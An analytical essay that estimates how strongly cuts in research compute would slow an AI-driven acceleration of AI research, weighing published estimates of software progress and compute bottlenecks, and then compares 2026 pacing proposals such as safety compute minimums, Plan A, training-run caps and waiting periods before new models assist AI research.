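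The usual disagreement is about how much software progress depends on large experiments. If researchers have to test their ideas in large experiments, losing chips slows software progress nearly as much as it slows training. It slows software progress much less if more or better researchers can manage with fewer and smaller experiments. This is more complicated when the researchers are AIs, because they also need chips to run.

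The evidence on α is indirect, because nobody outside the companies has seen a leading lab work with a tenth of its chips. Forecasters have more evidence on β, which they can infer from how fast software has improved so far.

### Measuring software progress

Takeoff models have often assumed that software efficiency triples every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of about sixfold. Their method has three steps:

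1. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 test scores. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty.
2. They worked out how much capability extra training compute buys, by comparing models of different sizes within the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. Models in a family share the same algorithms and data. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units of capability.
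3. They subtracted the contribution of compute from the progress of the most capable models. The remainder was about 0.30 units a year, and a company would need about six times the compute to get the same gain without better software.

The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so software accounts for slightly more than half of their progress.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because of the second step. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives fourfold, while LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at models with the best algorithms of their time instead of the most capable models, they got ninefold.

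*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a different method, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, and estimates 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. An informal LessWrong post gives a much higher number in its title, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. One commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms by using a lot of compute, so later models could match them with far less compute.

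These figures imply different values of β. On a steady trend, research effort has to grow β times as fast as software, because that is how fast the problems get harder. Suppose α is 0.6, research compute grows 3.6-fold a year and the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold, as OpenAI's staff has. Research effort then grows about 2.6-fold a year, which gives:

| Software gain per year | Source of the figure | Implied β | N for a tenfold cut |
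|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Near the bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 3.5 times | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 20 times | Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 only | 0.3 | 5.0 |

Any value from 3.5-fold to 20-fold gives an N between five and six. The slowdown gets much larger only if software has been improving very slowly, which would mean that researchers have been making small gains despite a lot of work.

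### Anthropic's training runs

In the December 2026 statement on pretraining loss, Kaplan wrote that recent gains in capabilities have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

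Outsiders probably underestimated software progress if they overestimated the growth in training compute. Overestimating compute by a constant factor wouldn't affect its growth rate, but overestimating it by a growing factor would. Suppose effective compute has grown about 11-fold a year, but training compute grew only twofold instead of 3.6-fold. Software must then have improved 5.4-fold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort as in the table, β falls from about 0.9 to 0.6 and N from 6.1 to 5.6.

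Some of Kaplan's evidence concerns models with nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning probably explains most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. But it takes compute as well as better methods, so not all of that gap is software progress as the takeoff models define it.

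A compute cut could still matter a lot even if most progress comes from algorithms. Kaplan also thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made much the same two points. A company can train an excellent model with fairly little compute after using an enormous amount to find out how. The statement is therefore good evidence that software has improved quickly, but weak evidence about α.

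### Algorithms that only work at scale

The takeoff models treat an algorithm as equally useful at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers trained small models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made a small model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older type of network, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. The total gain was still below a factor of 100 after including published estimates for improvements they didn't test.

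Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from two changes that help more as models get bigger. The first is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers needed about an eighth of the computation that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The advantage grows to about 350-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly what a typical notable model used in 2023. The second change is a better division of computation between larger models and more training data, which adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured in orders of magnitude.

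The newer reconstruction extrapolates a long way, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and it covers innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited the transformer with about 20% of the gains over nine years, compared with 72% in the newer reconstruction. If the newer work is right, software improved about 2.1-fold a year up to 2023. The same calculation as before then gives a β of about 1.3 and an N of 6.7.

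After a compute cut, however, a company wouldn't go back to LSTMs. Takeoff models count effective compute in units of 2025 algorithms, so it doesn't matter how much better those are than 2012 algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues similarly point out that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network at a time, appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

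If the algorithms companies discover from now on depend on scale, a cut in compute slows progress in two ways that the formula for N leaves out. The new algorithms would give smaller gains in smaller training runs. They would also be harder to find, because an idea that works only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment. The second effect raises α. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

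Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect on takeoff is small, and illustrates it with made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency improvement. But at the 2025 scale, the 2026 algorithms might be only 2.5 times as efficient as the 2025 ones. The 2.5-fold figure is the right one for a takeoff on a fixed supply of chips.

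Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so the error would be small. Public estimates are more prone to this error because they compare models from different years. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms might improve faster at large scales and say they lacked the data to check.

A tenfold cut is also more severe than the case Davidson considers, because training runs would shrink instead of staying the same size. In another of Davidson's examples, mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 3.1-fold at 10^24. A company that had to cut its training runs from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would then lose nearly a quarter of the benefit.

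### Experiments and researchers

The AI Futures Project based α on a poll of AI researchers. Researchers know how often they wait for chips, so their opinion is some evidence. But most have never experienced anything close to a tenfold cut in compute, and nobody has yet worked at a company where AI does all the research. Forethought also relied partly on surveys to estimate the strength of compute bottlenecks.

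Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. An elasticity above 1 means a company can fairly easily replace scarce compute with more researchers, while one below 1 means extra researchers soon lack the compute they need.

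Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies responded by using so much more compute per researcher that its share of their budgets rose, as you would expect if compute can replace researchers' work. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

They then counted experiments instead of raw computation. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, its price has risen, because those runs have grown faster than the price of computation has fallen. The companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests they had no alternative. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra researchers almost useless without more experiments.

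It is hard to choose between two such different answers with only 27 data points. The raw-compute version uses better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. The experiment version depends heavily on assuming that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that it used about nine times as much for everything else as for final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't distort the estimate if the true ratio were constant, but if it has risen over time, the companies could run more and more frontier-sized experiments, and the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

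How far software progress depends on compute may depend on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it. Other recent work mostly leaves the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiments, training and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment and training bottlenecks out of its model and calls this an important restriction.

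### What a cut does to automated researchers

Whether takeoff happens at all depends heavily on how easily research labor can substitute for experiment compute. This has less effect on N, because a compute cut reduces both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run.

Whitfill and Wu assume that a company with a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the labor has a tenth of the research input. Once AI does all the work, both experiments and labor run on chips, so cutting a company's compute tenfold also cuts its research input tenfold, whether or not labor can replace experiments. Being able to replace experiments with labor protects a company from compute cuts only while it has human researchers.

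Researchers often try the same things, and some work has to happen in order, so α is below 1. With an α of 0.6, ten times as many researchers running ten times as many experiments make about four times as many discoveries.

Substitution would matter much more if a company lost its experiments and training but could still run all its AI researchers. Suppose there is no duplication, experiments and labor start out equally important, and AI then makes labor 100 times as abundant. With an elasticity of 2.58, α for experiments alone falls to about 0.06, and with β at 0.8 the cut slows takeoff only threefold. With an elasticity of 0.5, α rises to 0.99 and the cut slows takeoff nearly tenfold.

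Counting experiments by their size relative to training runs implies that a tenfold cut in compute would hardly slow the search for better algorithms. Experiments and training runs would both shrink, so the company could run as many frontier-sized experiments as before. This makes sense only if the company needs to know what works at its new, smaller scale. If it is still improving a model it built before the cut, it needs to know what works at the old scale, and it can run only a tenth as many tests. The second case seems closer to the continuing run in the AI Futures Project's model.

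The acceleration at Anthropic comes closest to a real test of whether labor can replace compute. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI. If that is right, extra labor has sped up software progress considerably. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

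Anthropic's progress doubled in speed once, in late 2025, and large-scale reinforcement learning may be a simpler explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be credited with the speedup. Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later, in which case its acceleration is very weak evidence about whether AI labor can replace experiments.

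### Returns to software research

Forethought summarizes the strength of the software feedback loop in one number, r, the returns to software research. Roughly, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the cognitive labor that goes into improving it. If the supply of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, software progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

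Forethought's median estimate for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought started from historical data on AI research, then adjusted for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter over time. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu.

The parameter r equals m/β, where m is the percentage growth in research effort for each one percent gain in software efficiency. To get β from r, a forecaster has to know m, which depends on how much labor contributes to research and how much parallel work is wasted.

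Suppose labor accounts for two-thirds of research input and α is 0.6 once AI does all the research. Then m is 0.4, and Forethought's estimates give:

| r | Implied β | Time for each doubling of software, compared with the last | N for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 52% longer | 6.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | 5% shorter | 5.0 |
| 3.6 | 0.11 | 18% shorter | 4.4 |

The ninefold range in r covers takeoffs that fizzle as well as ones that accelerate sharply, but N changes by less than two. Forecasters can therefore disagree strongly about an intelligence explosion and still roughly agree on how much a compute cut would slow it.

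Forethought's model would give a somewhat smaller N. In that model, better software immediately lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, whereas the formula for N ties research effort to the capability of the trained model. Under Forethought's assumption, training doesn't delay the software loop, and the cut slows the loop only by reducing research effort about fourfold. If r is at least 1, the slowdown over a long takeoff is then close to fourfold.

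Other estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they treat experiment compute as a separate bottleneck. If labor accounts for only two-thirds of research input, and the estimates don't already allow for this, the range drops to 0.8–1.3.

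*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes a labor share of about 0.67 and returns to total research input of about 0.95 for OpenAI from the same work. Multiplying them gives an r of 0.64, which is too low for software progress to accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. Accounting for scale-dependent algorithms would lower these estimates of r further. With Davidson's made-up numbers, this correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would bring Forethought's median from 1.2 to 0.9.

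### A forecast in which software follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which Whitfill wrote with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker in November 2025, assumes that experiment compute is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. Researchers, human or automated, don't appear in the main model. The argument goes as follows:

1. AI's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
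2. Algorithms improve according to the usual law, in which ideas get harder to find, but research effort depends only on experiment compute.
3. In the long run, algorithms can then improve only in proportion to the growth of experiment compute.
4. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The relation between effective compute and time horizon must therefore be a power law, in which the same percentage increase in effective compute always gives the same percentage increase in time horizon.

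If companies keep the same split of compute between training and experiments, the growth of time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

The paper tests the fourth step on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms, so time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation. This rose to 95% after a correction for the smaller Llama models' higher ratio of training data to model size. The slope implies that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

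Most of those time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it supports the link between compute and time horizon but can't show whether better algorithms depend on compute. That assumption matters most for predicting the effect of a compute cut.

The paper bases its forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer, and AI that completes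 week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model, whose numbers keep growing when compute growth slows. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. Leaving out human researchers therefore hardly affects the result, but leaving out AI researchers does, because their contribution could grow far faster than OpenAI's staff.

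### Where the two models clash

The AI Futures Model uses the same law of diminishing returns and gives a broadly similar result, that progress depends heavily on compute growth as long as people do most of the research.

The AI Futures Model and the time-horizon paper disagree about software progress once AI can do the research. In the AI Futures Model, more capable AI increases research effort even when the supply of chips is fixed, so progress can accelerate after a freeze. In the time-horizon paper, each doubling of software after a freeze takes longer than the last.

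A tenfold cut in compute therefore makes takeoff take about six times as long in the AI Futures Model. In the time-horizon paper there is no takeoff, and freezing compute would be enough to make progress fade. The paper also assumes that algorithms and capability adjust to compute immediately, so it isn't designed to model sudden cuts and leaves out the training delays that the AI Futures Project added to its model in August 2026.

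The paper acknowledges that its forecasts hold only if software alone can't drive a takeoff, or until such a takeoff begins. Evidence published since the paper makes it less likely that progress simply follows compute. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR found another doubling at Anthropic. Neither finding fits a model in which progress can double only if the growth of compute doubles. But if nostalgebraist is right, both were one-off jumps from a new training method, and the paper could still be a good guide to the long run.

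### What happens to the 3.5-to-8 interval

With β at 0.8, the AI Futures Project's 80% interval for N corresponds to an α between about 0.2 and 0.8. A research operation ten times as large makes 1.5 times as much progress at the low end of that range and nearly seven times as much at the high end.

The measurements of software progress favor the lower half of the interval. Sixfold annual gains and Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated point to a lower β and an N of about 5.5. Forethought's assumption that better software immediately adds AI researchers would lower N to about four. An N of 3.5 also requires a lower α, and the companies' spending is some evidence against a very low α. OpenAI would have little reason to spend nine times as much on its other research compute as on final training runs if most of that research compute made little difference.

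The upper end is less certain. If duplication among automated researchers is mild, α is close to 1 and N is close to ten, whatever the value of β. Scale-dependent algorithms would also raise N, because they make small experiments less informative and small training runs less efficient. The evidence so far gives little reason to narrow the interval, and a reasonable forecaster might keep the bottom at 3.5 and raise the top from 8 to 9 or more. A median of five or six is still reasonable.

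## Pacing policies as inputs to the model

A tenfold cut in research compute slows takeoff about sixfold in the median simulation, but few of the 2026 pacing proposals are tenfold cuts. Some would move chips from research to customers, some would restrict which AI systems may do research, and one would let training compute grow while holding back better algorithms. The slowdown depends on which part of the model a rule changes: training throughput (T), experiments, automated researchers or software efficiency (S).

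The AI Futures Project has simulated some of its own proposals. Nobody has published simulations of most other proposals, so the slowdowns here are hand calculations with the model's equations, using a compute elasticity α of 0.6 and a fishing-out exponent β of 0.8. They are rough estimates of the size of each effect, not forecasts.

### Moving chips away from research

The simplest proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause, in which companies have to use all their computing power to serve customers. Training throughput falls to zero, so effective compute stops growing and the slowdown is infinite while the pause lasts. Software can still improve a little, because people can think of better algorithms without running anything. If S rises 1.5-fold during the pause, progress when training resumes is 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.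 Companies could also generate training data to use after the pause.

The pause is meant as a stopgap. The next option would let companies train but require them to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of work done on the chips reserved for safety. A company that used those chips to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. The minimum share reserved for safety would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and rise to 25% if publication worked as intended.

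For its simulation, the AI Futures Project assumed that safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, for a total of 10%. This isn't a tenfold cut, because companies don't use all their compute for research today. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies use about half, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?* Going from half to 10% is a fivefold cut. With research compute frozen at the new level, the formula gives:

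| How much the safety share helps capabilities | Compute left for capabilities | Size of the cut | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | Tenfold | 6.0 |
| As much as another 5% of compute | 10% | Fivefold | 3.5 |
| As much as capabilities research would | 30% | 1.7-fold | 1.5 |

If the publication rule failed completely, the policy would lose most of its effect, even if every company met its percentages.

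Serving customers could also become a way to train. A company could have a partner generate data, or practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and buy back the results. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. If companies recovered another 10% of their compute through this loophole, the fivefold cut would shrink to 2.5-fold, and takeoff would be only about twice as slow.

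A fixed percentage also restricts research less as companies buy more chips. If their total compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a fivefold cut in the research share delays any milestone by at most 15 months. A takeoff of 1.5 years would lengthen to at most about 2.8 years, compared with about five years if research compute stayed frozen. To keep it frozen, the government would have to lower the research share from 10% to 2.8% after one year and to 0.8% after two. The proposal does have the government measure how capable the models are and adjust the percentages.

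As a first step, the AI Futures Project recommends a trial of a safety minimum of 5% to 20%. Even a 20% minimum would slow takeoff only about 1.5-fold if all the chips came from capabilities research and none of the results helped capabilities. It might not slow takeoff at all, because a company could instead use chips that were serving customers. The main benefits of a trial are the safety research and the practice in enforcing the rule.

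### Plan A

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Hamamoto's summary of the scenario and its supplements, the two governments stop all new training in 2029 while they locate the world's AI chips, but existing models keep running. When training resumes in 2030, the governments steer companies toward larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data center but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread.

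This is nearly the opposite of a compute cut, because it restrains S while T keeps rising. The scenario's thresholds for declaring chips imply that world AI compute equals about 280 million Nvidia H100 chips around 2029. It reaches the equivalent of 60 billion in 2034, which means it grows roughly 2.9-fold a year. If training throughput grew at that rate and software stood still, growth in effective compute would also settle at 2.9-fold a year, compared with nearly 11-fold on recent trends. Five years at the slower rate would add a little over two orders of magnitude.

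In the scenario, if there is no agreement, an Automated Coder (AC) speeds up AI research fivefold in early 2030. The speedup reaches 25-fold by mid-2030, 250-fold by the end of that year, and 10,000-fold when superintelligence arrives in early 2031. Eli Lifland's median estimate of the time from AC to an AI capable of taking over is about one year in such a race and about six years under Plan A.

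The six-to-one ratio matches the slowdown from a tenfold compute cut only by coincidence. Lifland was judging a range of ways to carry out Plan A, and compute doesn't set the pace in any simple way. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time, followed by a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. If the ceiling holds, the governments decide how long takeoff lasts.

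A ceiling is hard to maintain while the number of chips is growing. A reader of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that the world could not have millions of AIs as good as top experts for years without somebody producing superintelligence. The model supports this worry, because that many AI researchers would enormously increase research effort, and there would be plenty of training compute to use their discoveries. Plan A can work only if regulators keep most of those AIs away from research on better AI. A defender of the plan replied that all legal AI research would be closely regulated and open to inspection, and that new designs have rarely worked with far less compute than the frontier uses.

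A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would be short of staff, busy with many other complaints, and often unaware of a new technique until several companies had copied it. Halving the growth of software would make a software-driven takeoff a little less than twice as long, far short of six times.

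The same commenter was more confident that governments could control chips and chip factories, because these are physical objects. Another preferred a version of Plan A that lets algorithms improve but heavily restricts the supply of compute, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. If takeoff would last one year on existing chips, gaining 15 years requires cutting compute 35-fold, and gaining 30 years requires cutting it about 80-fold. These cuts are very large, but governments willing to dismantle chip factories could eventually reach them. A smaller cut would be enough if it began well before AC.

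### A cap on one run, on all research or on new chips

Three limits that all sound like limits on compute have very different effects in the model.

A government could cap the number of operations in any single training run. This wouldn't limit experiments, because a company could still do as many runs under the cap as it likes, and running automated researchers isn't training. The company could even do more experiments than before, using the chips that would have trained a larger model.

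The best model the company can train then has an effective compute equal to the cap multiplied by S. This is the old formula, E = C × S, with C held constant. The formula is reasonable here because the company starts each run from scratch with its latest algorithms. Once the company reaches the cap, its models improve only as fast as its software does. On recent trends, that makes progress about 2.2 times slower. If AI made software improve ten times as fast as it does now, the cap would slow progress by only about 12%.

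A lower cap mostly adds a one-off delay. Suppose the cap is a tenth the size of the company's last run. The company keeps its existing model, which can go on doing research, and new models overtake it once software is ten times as efficient. That takes about two years if efficiency triples every year, but only two and a half months if software improves ten times as fast. The cap therefore causes the shortest delay in the fastest takeoffs, which are the ones that most worry its supporters. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, so a cap at that level would have allowed them.

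The cap's effect depends heavily on what counts as one run. If a company could add reinforcement learning to an existing model and count it as a new run, it could train the same model in stages, and the cap would hardly restrain it. The cap would be stronger than these calculations suggest if the best new algorithms worked only at large scale, because it would keep companies from testing or using them.

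A cap on total research compute covers experiments, automated researchers and training together, so a company can't get around it by moving chips between the three. The formula for N describes this case. The cap is harder to enforce, because an inspector has to know what the chips are doing, not just how many a company has or how long its largest run lasted.

A freeze on new chips is easier to check, but on its own it does little to slow a fast takeoff, because most progress then comes from software. Companies could also respond by moving chips from serving customers to research. A company that went from using half its compute for research to using all of it would double its research compute and speed up takeoff about 1.7-fold, though it would lose its revenue.

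A freeze gets stricter over time if companies can't replace old chips. The commenter who favored controls on chip factories thought most AI chips break after about five years. If a company lost 30% of its remaining chips each year, it would have about a sixth of its compute left after five years, and progress would be about four times slower than with a constant supply.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies a larger difference between a run cap and a freeze, because only experiment compute improves algorithms in its model. Algorithms would keep improving at their usual rate under a run cap, since experiment compute could keep growing, but algorithmic progress would steadily fade under a freeze.

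| Limit | What it changes | Slowdown at today's rate of progress | Slowdown in a fast, software-driven takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs capped at their current size | Size of the largest run | About 2.2 | About 1.1 |
| No growth in the number of chips | Growth of training, experiments and automated researchers | At least 2.2 | At least 1.1 |
| Research compute cut tenfold, then frozen | Training, experiments and automated researchers | At least 13 | At least 6.7 |

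All three rows compare progress with that of a company whose compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, so the last row combines the effect of the freeze with the sixfold slowdown from the cut.

### Older AI researchers and waiting periods

Other proposals restrict the AI systems that do the research rather than the chips. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor, and Anthropic already waits 14 days.

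Both rules change only the quality of the automated researchers. The company still has as many chips, runs as many experiments and trains models as fast as before. But its research effort now depends on how capable its AI was some time ago, which weakens the part of the feedback loop where better AI finds better algorithms.

The formula for N can't describe a waiting period. It relies on the fact that a company with less compute goes through the same takeoff more slowly, with AI of a given capability always doing the research at the corresponding stage. A waiting period lasts a fixed amount of calendar time, so ninety days is a larger share of a fast takeoff than of a slow one.

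A simple example shows the difference. Suppose each order of magnitude of effective compute takes half as long as the one before, starting at eight months, and that the speed of progress depends only on the capability of the AI doing the research. Different waiting periods then give:

| Order of magnitude | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8.3 months | 9.5 months | 12.5 months |
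| Second | 4 months | 4.3 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| Third | 2 months | 2.3 months | 3.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth | 1 month | 1.3 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 15 months | 16 months | 20.5 months | 29 months |

A nine-month wait makes the first order of magnitude take about 1.6 times as long and the fourth take four times as long. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the nine-month rule likewise allows faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability than minimum shares for customers and safety do. This puts more of the extra time late in takeoff, where the project's forecasters want it.

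Amodei's 90 days would add five and a half months in this example, and Anthropic's 14 days would add one month. These figures are probably too low, because the example ignores that an older AI would be working on newer and harder problems. Still, a wait of 60 to 90 days slows progress only mildly compared with any of the large compute cuts, but it gives the company time to test a model before the model helps design the next one.

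A waiting period also adds proportionally less time to takeoff when compute has already been cut. On its own, the nine-month rule nearly doubles the length of the 15-month takeoff. If a compute cut has already made that takeoff six times slower, so that it lasts 90 months, adding the rule raises it to 108 months, an increase of only a fifth. This is because AI improves so slowly after the cut that a nine-month-old model isn't far behind the newest one.

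The AI Futures Project also considers a fixed limit on the capability of AI used for research, or a ban on using AI for research. Either would break the feedback loop rather than delay it. If chips and research effort stayed constant, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 1.7 times as long as the last, so progress would keep slowing.

These rules can appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development. If AI contributes little to research, an older model is nearly as good as a new one, so companies lose almost nothing by following the rules. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. They might also have to allow exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, and companies could exploit those exceptions.

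### Rules that respond to risk

The rules described so far all slow development whether or not it is dangerous at the time. If a government could run it well, the AI Futures Project would prefer a system that limits the risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over the coming period, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a set maximum.

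The proposal illustrates this with a takeoff that lasts 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75% risk of AI taking over. The forecasters suppose that the system could reduce that risk to about 40%, and that with three leading companies, each would then run an average risk of about 1% a month.

At that rate, three companies would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months, if their risks are independent. The full-speed takeoff lasts about as long, 18 months, but its monthly risk per company would be about 2.5%. So in this example nearly all of the improvement comes from lowering the monthly risk rather than from extra time.

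A risk limit could still change any quantity in the model, depending on how a company chose to meet it. One example in the proposal is an agreement among companies to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. This has the same effect on training as cutting T tenfold but does not affect experiments, so takeoff would be about 2.8 times slower. Another company might spend more on monitoring and keep its training speed. A company with strong evidence that its next model was safe would not have to slow down.

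The Institute for Progress proposes a similar policy with a narrower trigger. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or making society better able to withstand misuse.

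This policy changes nothing in the model until a company reaches a threshold. After that, the effect depends on how much research the company gives up, and the Institute for Progress proposes no percentage. If training were left alone, takeoff would be about 1.5 times slower if the shift halved research effort and about 3.6 times slower if it cut research effort tenfold. The compute formula doesn't apply because it assumes that experiments, automated researchers and training all shrink by the same factor, while this policy would target the riskiest work and could reassign people as well as chips.

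The two organizations also have different aims. The AI Futures Project wants to make takeoff much longer. The Institute for Progress would accept AI progress much faster than today's, as long as it didn't produce a daily jump like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which greatly improved AI's ability to attack computer systems. For now, it recommends only that a government agency draft guidelines with the companies. These would include thresholds and plans for moving researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable.

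### The case against pacing

The most obvious downside of slowing AI is that its benefits arrive later. The Institute for Progress mentions economic growth, scientific breakthroughs and cures for diseases, and says no government should lightly decide to slow down. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who supports the plan, goes further and calls holding back technology historically one of the worst possible bets. He also points out that advanced AI might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so at some point a longer delay adds more danger than it removes.

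Supporters reply that pacing delays future models without taking away existing ones. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argued that AI would transform the economy even if it stayed at today's level. If companies currently use half their compute for research, a rule that 70% must serve customers would give customers 40% more compute, and prices would probably fall. Customers would lose more over time, as they miss out on the better models that the research would have produced.

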